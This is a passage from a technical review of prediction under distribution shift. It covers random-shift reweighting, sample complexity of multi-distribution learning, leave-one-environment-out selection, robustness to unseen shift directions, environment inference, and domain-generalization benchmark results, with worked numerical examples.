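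They also predicted whether molecules would be active in four laboratory tests, with groups of structurally similar molecules as environments.

| Laboratory test | Pooled fit | Best invariance-based method | Random intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 81.0% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| 686979 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 82.8% |
| 504332 | 64.9% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| 686978 | 65.4% | 72.7% | 77.1% |

I would be cautious about these accuracies. In the second and third tests, the new method's accuracy was the same to three decimals in every repetition, as it would be if the method called every molecule inactive. If 86.6% of the molecules in the third test were inactive, giving each one a 13.4% chance of being active would have a mean squared error of 0.116, slightly lower than the method's 0.120. The method's clear lead over the others may therefore come mostly from avoiding their overconfident mistakes.

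### Large shifts, few environments and missing target data

One objection is that some shifts are neither small nor random. Jin and colleagues warn against using the model when recruitment changes, for example when one study enrols university students and the next only middle-aged people. A method that measures the shift from the inputs would also fail in the three-environment example. The inputs have the same means and variances in every environment, so the method would detect no shift, even though the second coefficient changes.

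Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, respond with a two-step model. First, a systematic shift changes the distribution of some inputs, and then a random reweighting affects everything. They correct the systematic part by reweighting individuals and reduce the random part by pooling datasets. To separate the two, they look for inputs whose averages differ by more than random reweighting would explain. For example, if the random reweighting moves standardised averages by about 0.1, the samples are large and there are ten inputs to check, the method would flag any input whose average differs by more than about 0.28.

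Jin and Rothenhäusler tested this on estimates of average outcomes and treatment effects, not on regressions. For experiments that 25 laboratories repeated, a version that treats all shifts as random reduced the error by up to 40% compared with a standard adjustment for covariate shift. On data from sites that researchers chose to be different, the two-step version usually had the lowest error, but the purely random version came close. For the share of people earning over $50,000 in different American states, both versions improved on the standard adjustment, but their intervals missed the true value too often in California, New York and Tennessee. They suspect that outcomes shifted more than inputs in those states. Their model uses a single shift strength for both, and a check on inputs cannot detect that outcomes shifted more.

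A second objection is that a handful of environments provides little information about how environments vary. The reweighting model partly avoids this problem because its weights are estimated from many averages within each environment. With four source tissues and 1,000 gene pairs, the regression for the weights has 997 degrees of freedom. With four sources and a hospital record of only ten inputs, it would have seven, and effectively fewer if the inputs are strongly correlated. The random-intercept model lacks this advantage because each environment supplies only one intercept. For data collected over time, *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds a different kind of structure by letting the reweighting factors in each period depend on those in earlier periods, though it acknowledges that random shift is a strong assumption.

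Choosing source weights under the reweighting model also requires data from the target, at least the averages of its inputs, while the random-intercept model needs none. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) shows that averages for subgroups can be enough. Its method starts from a predictor trained on one source and moves it a single step in a direction computed from the target's averages. The best step is shorter when the averages come from few observations and longer when the shift is strong. Under the random-shift model, any step up to twice the best length lowers the expected error, the same margin as for partial pooling.

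The method was tested on daily sales of 50 items in ten shops, with one shop as the source and another as the target. The differences between shops looked roughly normally distributed and were larger than sampling noise, as the model predicts. The method's error was lower than that of the source's own predictor and close to the error from choosing the step length with the test data. However, the summaries it uses can include average outcomes, such as a shop's mean sales of each item. A new hospital with no recorded outcomes yet could supply only averages of its inputs.

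## How much data it takes to do well in every environment

Suppose 20 hospitals supply data for a shared predictor that all 20 will use. The predictor has to work well at each hospital, and a low average error doesn't guarantee that. In linear regression, pooling reduced the amount of data needed by averaging out noise, but that calculation assumed every environment had the same design and similar coefficients. Multi-distribution learning is the study of how much sharing reduces the data needed without those assumptions. Almost all of its theorems concern classification, where the outcome is yes or no and the error is the share of wrong predictions.

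The goal, as in group DRO, is a small worst error over K environments. *Open Problem* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) defines a method as successful if, with high probability, its worst error is within ε of the lowest worst error achievable by any single classifier in a chosen class. The sample complexity is the smallest total number of labelled observations that guarantees this for any set of K environments.

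The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the class of rules is. The VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "high risk above a certain age" can label one patient either way, but they can't call the younger of two patients high risk and the older one low risk, so their VC dimension is 1. Linear rules with an intercept have a VC dimension of one more than the number of inputs, so d is roughly analogous to the number of coefficients in a regression.

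### One expensive fit and many cheap tests

Learning a classifier in one environment takes about d/ε² observations in general. The ε² appears because an error rate measured on n observations fluctuates by about 1/√n. Learning separately in each of K environments takes K times as many observations, or about dK/ε².

Measuring the error of one fixed classifier takes only about 1/ε² observations, however large d is. The factor d comes from having to compare many classifiers on the same data, some of which look good by luck. If the environments can share the search and pay separately only for the measurements, the total falls to about

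(d + K)/ε².

With d = 100, K = 20 and ε = 0.05, this is 48,000 observations, compared with 800,000 for separate learning. A single environment needs 40,000, and each of the 20 environments adds 400 for measurement. These figures, like the others below, ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only orders of magnitude.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues proved in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) that this rate, which matches a known lower bound, is achievable. Like group DRO training, their algorithm alternates between fitting a classifier to the weighted environments and raising the weights of those with larger errors. The final predictor picks one of the fitted classifiers at random each time it is used.

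The procedure takes about 1/ε² rounds, so collecting fresh data for every fit would bring the total to (d + K)/ε⁴ observations. Zhang and colleagues reuse old observations and collect more for fitting only when some environment's weight has doubled. They showed that, up to logarithms, at most 2ʲ environments ever reach a weight of about 2⁻ʲ, which keeps the total near (d + K)/ε². Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, independently reached almost the same rate by a different method and concluded that learning from many distributions is no harder than learning from one.

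However, the guarantee is relative to the best shared classifier. If two hospitals require opposite answers for the same patients, every shared classifier is wrong at least half the time in one of them, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to do better. Learning a separate classifier for each hospital, with 800,000 observations, would achieve each hospital's own lowest error. Part of the saving comes from accepting an easier target, unless one classifier is best in every hospital.

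### Learn on the mixture, test and repeat

When the environments share a best classifier, a simpler procedure works. Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao introduced it in 2017, and *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) adapted it to noisy labels. An environment is called unsettled if it does not yet have a good enough classifier.

1. Draw observations from an equal mixture of all unsettled environments, and fit one classifier to them.
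2. Test this classifier on new observations from each unsettled environment.
3. Assign it to the environments where it passes, and repeat with the rest.

Each round settles at least half of the remaining environments. The excess error in an environment is the classifier's error there minus the shared best classifier's error there. Step 1 uses enough data to make the average excess error over the unsettled environments at most a small number a. Excess error is never negative, because the shared classifier is the best one in every environment. If more than half of the unsettled environments had an excess error of 2a or more, the average would be above a. So at least half have an excess error below 2a, and the test is set to pass them.

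Twenty environments therefore take at most five rounds, which means at most five fits instead of 20. The argument fails when no single classifier is best in every environment, because a classifier can then do better than the common benchmark in one environment and worse in another, and the gain and the loss cancel in the average.

If the shared classifier makes no errors, learning one environment takes about d/ε observations and a test takes about 1/ε, since a classifier with a 5% error rate makes one mistake in 20 cases on average. The total is about (d + K)/ε, or 2,400 in the example, compared with 40,000 for separate learning.

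### The cost of certifying each environment

Real labels are seldom that clean. Hanashiro and colleagues studied bounded label noise, which means that the correct label can differ from the shared classifier's answer, but for every kind of patient the probability of this is at most some η below one half. In a single environment, such noise does little harm. As long as η is not close to one half, about d/ε observations still suffice. One might therefore hope for (d + K)/ε across K environments, but they proved that any method needs at least on the order of

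d/ε + K × min(1/ε², d/ε).

The second term comes from the observations needed to test whether a classifier is good enough in each environment. Suppose that the noise is 25%, so even the best classifier is wrong a quarter of the time, and the test has to distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of 30%. In 20 observations, these rates give five and six expected mistakes, a difference that chance easily hides. With 400 observations, which is the formula's 1/ε² for ε = 0.05, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, and the difference starts to become visible.

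Another way to test the candidate is to learn a good classifier from that environment's own data, which takes d/ε observations, and compare the two on the same patients. They mostly agree, so most of the label noise cancels, as it does in regret, and the comparison needs only about 1/ε more observations. But the environment then already has a good classifier of its own, so the shared one is no longer needed.

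To show that no test can succeed with much less data, Hanashiro and colleagues constructed environments in which nearly all patients are of one common type and the rest are spread over d² rare types. The correct answer is either "no" for everyone or "yes" for an unknown set of d rare types in just one environment. Each environment has its own rare types, so data from one give no information about another, and a tester must sample all K. Any method that learns good classifiers can also solve this testing problem with few extra observations, so learning cannot take much less data than testing.

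### When sharing is worth it

The table compares the orders of magnitude for K = 20 and ε = 0.05.

| Labels | d = 100, separate | d = 100, shared | d = 10, separate | d = 10, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect classifier exists | 40,000 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 600 |
| Shared best classifier, constant noise | 40,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| No assumption | 800,000 | 48,000 | 80,000 | 12,000 |

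In the middle row, sharing can still cut the data by a factor of four at d = 100, but at d = 10 it saves nothing. The amount of data needed for certification doesn't depend on d once d exceeds 1/ε, so sharing helps when the classifier is hard to learn relative to checking it. For 20 environments and ε = 0.05, sharing starts to save data at a d of about 21. For any number of environments, sharing in this row cuts the data by at most a factor of about dε, which is five at d = 100.

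A stricter accuracy target favours separate learning. At ε = 0.01 and d = 100, sharing takes about 210,000 observations and separate learning 200,000. Less noise favours sharing, because the procedure needs about (ε + η)/ε² test observations per environment. With 1% noise, d = 10 and ε = 0.05, sharing takes about 700 observations and separate learning about 4,100. When the noise bounds are known, the algorithm of Hanashiro and colleagues compares the two totals at the start and uses the policy that needs fewer observations.

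These thresholds show what affects the amount of data needed, but they are unsuitable for planning a study. The lower bound formally holds only when both d and 1/ε are at least 40 million. The constants in the algorithm are also very conservative. With 25% noise and a 5% overall chance of failure, its formula gives about 118,000 test observations per environment in each round, whereas the order-of-magnitude estimate is 400.

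The amount of data needed also depends on the target. The procedure guarantees an error close to a known noise bound or, in a second version, close to the lowest achievable error in the noisiest environment. A hospital with low-noise data could meet either standard and still do much worse than if it had learned from its own data alone. Low regret everywhere means coming within ε of each environment's own unknown minimum error, which takes at least K√d/ε more observations, or 4,000 at d = 100. Nobody knows whether it takes as many observations as learning each environment separately.

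If no single classifier suits every environment, sharing data within groups of environments may still help. Hanashiro and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Deng and Qiao that learning takes about (md + K)/ε observations when the environments divide into m groups, each with its own nearly perfect classifier. In the example, three groups would need about 6,400 observations, while 20 groups of one environment each would need about as many as learning every environment separately.

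### Choosing where to sample next

All the reductions in sample size that the table shows from sharing depend on adaptive sampling, which means using the first results to decide where to collect more data. Awasthi and colleagues point out that when the data are collected in advance, learning in general requires on the order of dK/ε² samples, the same as separate learning.

A construction in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) explains why. Suppose that, of 100 environments, one needs 1,000 observations to learn, ten need 100 each and 89 need 10 each, but nobody knows which is which. Someone who must fix the sample sizes beforehand has to take 1,000 observations from every environment, or 100,000 in total. With three rounds of sampling, they can take 10 from each environment, then 100 from each of the 11 not yet learned, then 1,000 from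 the last, for a total of 3,100. Two rounds would take about 11,000.

A few rounds therefore give much of the benefit. Haghtalab and colleagues showed that when a perfect classifier exists, three rounds reduce the factor of K in the data needed for separate learning to about √K, and about log K rounds achieve the full reduction. In the general case, about √K rounds are enough, whereas earlier efficient algorithms needed a number of rounds that grew with 1/ε².

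Most of the hospital studies described earlier used existing databases, so these savings were not available to them. The savings could apply where records exist but labels are expensive, for example if doctors must review each chart to determine the outcome. Pooling in linear regression needed no adaptive sampling because an observation from one environment was informative about the others, which is not true in the worst cases of these theorems.

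### One predictor or one for each environment

The learn-and-test procedure gives different environments different classifiers. This works for 20 known hospitals, but it doesn't determine which classifier a new hospital should use. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) and *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, 2018) showed that, if a perfect classifier exists, learning a single classifier for all K environments takes only about ln K times as much data as learning in one environment, or about three times as much for 20 environments. With bounded noise, the lower bound also applies to a single classifier, but it is an open question whether a single classifier can achieve the same rate.

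In the general case, the single predictor of Zhang and colleagues picks at random among several fitted predictors, so two identical patients may get different predictions. They proved that requiring one fixed classifier from the original class can raise the amount of data needed back to the order of dK/ε². Linear predictors with squared error avoid this problem, because averaging the coefficients of the fitted predictors gives one fixed linear predictor whose squared error in each environment is at most the average error of picking among them at random.

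### What carries over to regression

Zhang and colleagues extended their theorem to numerical predictions with a bounded loss. They replaced the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class of predictors can match random plus and minus signs. For linear regression with d bounded coefficients, the total sample size is again about (d + K)/ε², where ε is now a difference in suitably scaled squared error. The theorem does not strictly cover the earlier linear examples, because their normally distributed noise makes the loss unbounded.

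*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* bounds the worst-case regret for squared error when the data are collected in advance. The bound is a multiple of the smallest worst-case regret that any predictor in the class could achieve, plus a term of order Bd/n. Here n is the total sample size, d is roughly the number of parameters in the class, and B is the largest factor by which any kind of observation can be more common in one environment than in the training data as a whole. If 20 equally large environments are identical, B is 1, and with d = 100 it takes about 2,000 observations to reduce the second term to ε = 0.05. If they have nothing in common, B is 20 and it takes about 40,000, the same as learning each environment separately. The same paper shows that worst-case raw error can approach its optimum no faster than 1/√n, because label noise cancels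 in regret but not in raw error.

Squared error also makes it possible to replace some labelled data with unlabelled data. A shared predictor sometimes has to be more complex than any single environment's model, like the bent line that beat a weighted average of three straight ones. In *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, Wegel, So and colleagues (2025) fit a simple model in each environment, use it to predict outcomes for unlabelled inputs, and train the complex shared model on those predictions. This works because regret under squared error depends only on how far the shared model's predictions are from each environment's best predictions.

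The number of labels then depends on the simple models, and only the number of unlabelled inputs depends on the complex one. But the general bound requires about Kd/ε⁴ labels, where d is now the dimension of the simple class. At ε = 0.05, this is fewer labels than training the complex model directly would need at the general rate only if the complex model's dimension is more than 400 times d. Wegel and colleagues proved much faster rates under stronger conditions, but the number of labels still grows in proportion to the number of environments, because each simple model learns only from its own environment.

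## Whether training environments reveal what shift to expect

In the three-environment example, even unlimited data from the training environments would not show which fit will work best in a new environment. The methods of the earlier sections all start from the same known coefficients, (1, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 0.5), and all give the first input a coefficient of 1. They differ in the second coefficient because they rest on different assumptions about a new environment with coefficients (1, t). The table shows how much error each fit adds to the unavoidable noise in that environment.

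| Fit | t = 2 | t = 0.5 | t = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment's own (1, 2) | 0 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Pooled (1, 1.5) | 0.25 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Minimax regret (1, 1.25) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 5.06 |
| Maximin (1, 0.5) | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Invariant (1, 0) | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

Each entry is the squared gap between t and the fit's second coefficient, so the fit whose coefficient is nearest t has the smallest entry. At t = 2 the new environment matches the first, so the fit to the first environment alone is exact. At t = 0.5 it matches the third, where the inputs explain the least variance, so the maximin fit is exact. At t = −1 the effect has changed sign, and the invariant fit is closest because its second coefficient is zero while the others are positive.

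Neither the pooled fit nor the minimax-regret fit is best in any column of the table, although in the training environments the pooled fit has the lowest average regret and the minimax-regret fit has the lowest worst-case regret. For values of t between those in the table, the minimax-regret fit is best from about 0.88 to 1.38 and the pooled fit from about 1.38 to 1.75. The table omits partial pooling and anchor regression because here both reduce to the pooled fit in an environment without labels.

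Anyone who knew t even roughly could choose well from this table.

### Estimating the spread from three environments

Suppose the second coefficient varies between environments according to a normal distribution, and the new environment comes from the same distribution. The values 2, 2 and 0.5 have a mean of 1.5 and an estimated variance of 0.75. With only three values, the 95% confidence interval for the variance is 0.2 to about 30, and the 95% prediction interval for t is −2.8 to 5.8, which includes every value of t in the table. If 20 environments had the same mean and variance, the prediction interval would be −0.4 to 3.4, and t = −1 would look unlikely.

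Performance scores have the same problem. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives an example in which a classifier trained on two of three medical centres predicts outcomes at the third. Its accuracy is 89%, 80% or 61%, depending on which centre is left out, and 76.7% overall. The formula used for t would give a prediction interval for a fourth centre from about 6% to over 100%. According to the guide, such a test measures sensitivity to the three observed shifts and does not prove how the classifier would perform at a fourth centre.

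### Leaving out one environment at a time

One can also use the same kind of test to choose between methods or set a method's robustness parameter. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) distinguishes three selection procedures. Pooled validation holds out some observations from every training environment and chooses the model that predicts them best. Leave-one-environment-out selection trains on all training environments but one, tests on the omitted one, repeats this for each environment, and chooses the settings with the best average performance. Oracle selection uses labelled data from the new environment, so it serves only as a benchmark for the other procedures.

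Leaving out a whole environment looks like the right rehearsal for a new one. In the running example, it gives these added errors:

| Omitted environment | Pooled | Minimax regret | Maximin | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Second | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Third | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Average | 1.13 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 3.42 |

The procedure rejects the invariant fit and cannot choose between pooling and minimax regret. It never tests values of t other than 2 and 0.5, so protection against t = −1 does not improve a method's score. The third row is also uninformative, because without the third environment the remaining two are identical and every method, including the invariance-based one, returns (1, 2). Omitting the most unusual environment gives the hardest test, but it also removes the data that would have made a cautious method's fit more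 conservative.

A rough calculation shows that the procedure will tend to select a small γ for anchor regression, however different the next hospital is. In the drug example, the best γ is the new hospital's squared shift in prescribing divided by the average squared shift in training. Suppose that K hospitals have policies drawn from one distribution with variance v. After we omit one, the others have an average squared distance of v(K − 2)/(K − 1) from their own mean. The omitted hospital's squared distance from that mean averages vK/(K − 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives K/(K − 2), which is 3 for three hospitals and 1.5 for six.

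This fits the γ values that Londschien and colleagues found for intensive care data, which were usually between 1 and 4 and which they thought too small for a children's hospital. They considered choosing γ by the worst result on a held-out database instead of the average result, but comparing results across databases is unreliable because their noise levels differ.

### How reliable selection has been

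Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether validating on left-out environments leads to better choices than pooled validation. The task was to choose among 64 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, for an image classifier. Zaveri used two image datasets to develop a rule that keeps the 16 combinations with the best pooled validation scores, then chooses the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation across left-out environments. Zaveri fixed this rule before looking at results on two other datasets, one of photographs from different camera locations and one of car interiors, with 14 target environments in total.

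The rule improved accuracy by 0.097 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better than pooled validation on five targets and worse on nine, even though its choice scored better on omitted training environments for all 14. Random variation in training was large enough that, for 11 of the 14 targets, repeating the training with another random seed could change which choice was better.

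Zaveri suggests that leaving out an environment also changes the fitting problem, since with three training environments each trial model is fitted to only two. On the development data, choosing by the average score on omitted environments gave a result 2.06 points worse than the best of the 64 combinations, while pooled validation gave one 0.94 points worse. The study covers ordinary training settings for one kind of network, so it does not show how well the procedure would choose between, say, a pooled and an invariant regression. It is still evidence against assuming that validation leads to better choices when it more closely imitates the move to a new environment.

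Selection can work well even when the new environment is much harder, as long as the candidates' errors stay in the same order. In the running example, more noise raises every fit's error by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged, but moving t from 2 to −1 reverses it. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained 48 neural networks per task and computed the rank correlation between the networks' errors on validation data from the training distribution and their errors after a shift. The correlation was 0.44 to 0.77 for predicting properties of molecules, but 0.01 and −0.10 for two protein tasks, where choosing a network by validation error was about as good as choosing at random.

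In the task with the negative correlation, every protein variant in the new data was fitter than the fittest one in the training data. The best network for those variants was four times as wide as the one that scored best in validation, and its learning rate was about twice as high. More validation data of the same kind would have led to the same wrong choice.

### Directions in which nothing has moved

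Suppose the hospitals in the drug example also record a second drug, which they all prescribe in the same way. Its dose has variance 2 and its regression coefficient is 1.5. The drug may raise the blood measurement by 1.5 per unit, or it may do nothing and be given in larger doses to patients with a higher measurement. The records look identical either way. Suppose a new hospital then gives everyone 3 units more. The mean squared error stays the same if the drug works, but rises by 1.5² × 9 = 20.25 if it does nothing.

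*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2024) derives the best possible guarantee in this situation. It uses the model behind anchor regression, with shifts only in the inputs. The training data then determine the true coefficients only along directions where the inputs' means or variances have shifted. For shifts in other directions, the worst-case error is only partially identified, meaning the data narrow it to a range.

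Kostin and colleagues therefore minimise the largest error over all shifts up to a given size and all coefficient lists that fit the training data. Without further assumptions this can be infinite, so they assume that the true coefficient list has length at most C. For the second drug alone, with coefficient b and a mean squared shift of γ′, the worst-case error is

error without the shift + γ′(C + |b|)².

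When there is no shift, moving b away from 1.5 raises the error by 2(b − 1.5)². With C = 3, the best b is (3 − 3γ′)/(2 + γ′) for γ′ up to 1. It falls from 1.5 at γ′ = 0 to 1 at γ′ = ¼ and zero at γ′ = 1, and stays at zero for larger shifts. The safest policy is then to ignore the drug, even though its coefficient never varied in training, which under an invariance-based method would be a reason to keep it.

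Ignoring the drug limits the damage but does not prevent it. At γ′ = 9, the worst-case error exceeds the error of least squares without a shift by 85.5 for b = 0 and by 182.25 for b = 1.5. The general theorem says that, for large new shifts, the lowest achievable worst-case error is

γ′(C² − ‖β_S‖²) + the lowest worst-case error over familiar shifts,

where β_S is the part of the true coefficient list that the training data identify, and the second term considers only predictors that ignore the new directions. The guarantee thus worsens in proportion to γ′ for every possible method. It usually worsens faster for anchor regression and pooling, because they keep using the inputs that never moved. If the shift lies entirely in new directions, those two methods get worse at the same rate.

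The weak point is C, which has to come from outside the data. With C = 30 instead of 3, the method would ignore the second drug at any squared shift above 0.1.

Shifts in directions not seen in training are probably the norm. Environments that differ only in their averages reveal at most one direction each, and Londschien and colleagues had 100 to 200 inputs but trained on at most six databases. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a related condition for finding the invariant part of the inputs. If that part has three dimensions out of ten, shifts that cover all of the other seven are generally enough to find it. Fewer environments can suffice only if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

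Kostin and colleagues also compared methods on gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained on untreated cells and on cells in which one of those three genes had been switched off, then tested on cells with the same gene or a different one switched off.

Anchor regression and DRIG did best when the test cells had only the familiar change. When a third of the cells had a new change, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the estimator designed for new directions had the lowest error. Its lead grew as the share of cells with new changes rose. DRIG may have done well in the gene test by Shen and colleagues because the training data included a separate experiment on each of the ten genes.

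### Choosing or inferring the environments

All this takes the environments as given, but someone has to decide whether an environment is a hospital, a ward or a year. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) shows how a coarse division can mislead. Its example uses photographs of cats and dogs that carry the photographer's signature. In both training environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, but the signatures that go with cats in one environment go mostly with dogs in the other. Comparing the environments therefore shows that the signature is spurious but makes the background look stable. Each environment is a mixture of two sources, and in the smaller one the cats are on grass, so separating the sources would show that the background is spurious too.

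Dividing the data into finer environments can only remove inputs from the set that looks invariant. One method tries to find such a division without source labels. It fits several regressions at once and assigns each observation to the one that describes it best. It then treats the resulting groups as environments and looks for inputs whose relation to the outcome is stable across them. It regroups the data using the rejected inputs and repeats. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) likewise sorts the data into groups that separate the spurious features as far as possible.

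However, grouping by outcome can create differences between groups. Suppose y = x + noise, where x and the noise are independent standard normals, and one group contains everyone whose noise has the same sign as x. The slope is then 1.64 in that group and 0.36 in the other, so an invariance-based method would discard x even though its relationship to y is stable.

*ZIN* (2022) proves that no algorithm can, in general, infer environments from mixed data alone. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a simple case. A stable feature disagrees with the label 20% of the time in each of two equally large environments, while a spurious one disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In the mixed data, both disagree 20% of the time. Swapping their roles would produce exactly the same mixed data, so any algorithm that is right in one case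 is wrong in the other. Inferring environments therefore requires some outside information about what distinguishes them.

One possible source is knowledge of how the data might change. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) create environments by applying a list of transformations to the training data, such as rotating or recolouring images, and learn how often to use each one. For errors between 0 and 1, their guarantee allows an extra error of √(ρ/2), where ρ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new mix of transformations and the learned one. The extra error is 0.1 for ρ = 0.02, but it reaches 1 at ρ = 2, where the guarantee no longer rules out any error. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes that no transformation on the list can produce, and it is much less obvious what the list should contain for hospital records than for images.

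The choice of anchor may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Londschien and colleagues tried four kinds of anchor for predicting blood lactate: the database; the database combined with ward, year, insurance and type of admission; the diagnosis codes; and the individual patient. With a suitable γ, linear anchor regression improved predictions for the Salzburg, Chicago and children's databases whichever anchor they used.

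### Unlabelled data from the new environment

A new hospital can often supply its patients' inputs before it has any outcomes. These show whether the inputs have moved in a new direction and how far, which determines the γ′ that Kostin and colleagues need. They can sometimes also show which inputs to trust. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study an outcome with one recorded cause, c, and one unrecorded cause, u:

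- y = c + u + noise
- x = u − c + noise

Here x does not cause y, but it carries information about u. With all variances equal to 1, the best fit is 1.5c + 0.5x, which has a mean squared error of 1.5, compared with 2 when c is the only input. If a new hospital measures x with extra noise of variance w, the error of this fit rises to 1.5 + w/4, so dropping x is better once w exceeds 2. The higher variance of x can be seen without any outcomes. Zuo and Wang's method uses many training environments to learn which such changes in the inputs indicate that an input will make predictions worse, then chooses the inputs for each new environment accordingly.

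But the variance of x also rises by w if patients at the new hospital differ more in u, and the distribution of the inputs is then the same as when the measurement is worse. With w = 4, the error with x is 2.5 in both cases. Without x, it is 2 if the measurement is worse and 6 if the patients are more varied, so no rule based on the inputs alone can choose correctly in both cases whether to use x.

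On hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, with each of 730 days treated as an environment, the method had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares. A regression that let every coefficient vary with a summary of the day's weather did better, at 30.4. Such flexibility is risky when a new environment lies far outside the training range. In predicting log income for American states, the flexible regression with a fixed summary had an error of 24.1 in Alaska, compared with 0.78 for least squares. Zuo and Wang's guarantee also relies on the assumption in question, that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones.

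Unlabelled data have been a poor basis for choosing between trained models. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained over 80,000 classifiers on brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images, and compared 13 criteria for choosing a model for a new dataset without using its labels. Even when the best criterion for each task was picked in hindsight, the chosen model was on average 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the best one available. No criterion was reliable across tasks. Labelling a few images from the new dataset narrowed the accuracy gap but did not close it.

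In the three-environment example, unlabelled data would give no information about t, but only a few labels would be needed to estimate it. With noise variance 1, a regression on 20 labelled patients from the new environment estimates t with a standard error of about 0.24, which is small enough to tell the three columns of the table apart.

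## Tests on environments held out of training

The training environments do not show how the next environment will differ, so the choice between pooled, robust and invariant fits must rest partly on how these methods have performed on other data. A test on one held-out environment is weak evidence about performance in a new one, such as another hospital, but many such tests can at least show whether the robust and invariant fits usually beat the pooled fit.

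### Image benchmarks

Before 2020, methods were hard to compare on new environments because each came with its own datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, introduced a common test called DomainBed, which runs nine algorithms on seven datasets under the three selection procedures described in the previous section. In PACS, one of the seven datasets, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and each style is held out of training in turn. They consider an algorithm incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings. Carefully tuned pooled training matched or beat the best published results, and no algorithm in the test exceeded its average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

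WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) uses shifts that arise in practice, such as new hospitals or countries. *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, 2025) collects earlier results for three WILDS tasks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a fourth, the star ratings in the last two rows.

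| Task and score | Pooled fit | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue at a new hospital, accuracy | 70.8% | 68.4% | 64.2% |
| Animals at new camera sites, F1 score | 31.0 | 23.9 | 15.1 |
| Wealth from satellite images, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| The same, worst group of places | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Star ratings by new reviewers, accuracy | 72.0% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| The same, reviewer at the 10th percentile | 54.2% | 53.3% | 52.4% |

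Group DRO did worse than the pooled fit in every row, even where the score measures performance on only the worst group. The tumour results vary by seven or eight points between training runs, so the order of the methods in that row could be due to chance. Starting from a network pretrained on everyday photographs raised the pooled fit's accuracy on the tumour data from 70.8% to 84.2%, a much larger change than any difference between the three methods.

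By 2026 some methods did better than pooled training on DomainBed, but IRM was not among them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average accuracies on four of the datasets, all with the same type of network. Pooled training had 59.8%, IRM 52.2%, and CORAL, which makes the features vary together in the same way in every environment, 58.1%. The best alternative listed, SAGM, reached 61.9%. It looks for network weights that can change slightly without raising the error much, rather than for invariant relations. Pooled training of a newer network also reached 61.9%, although it did worse than the older network on animals at new camera sites.

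Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several signals, such as video and sound. For each method, they chose among 11 settings using data from the training environments. They conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on pooled training.

One method, MOOSA, did better in the paper's own tables. With several training environments, it had a higher average accuracy than the pooled fit in all ten combinations of dataset and signals. Its lead was 1.0 point for judging the sentiment of recorded speech and 8.3 points (78.2% against 69.9%) for diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions. MOOSA gives the network extra tasks, such as reconstructing one signal from another, but does not minimise a worst-case error or search for invariant relations. A method that trains the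 features so that the environment is hard to identify from them gained only 1.0 point on the motor faults. Networks trained on the new operating conditions themselves reached 99.9%, so MOOSA closed less than a third of the gap between the pooled fit and those networks.

### Large pretrained models

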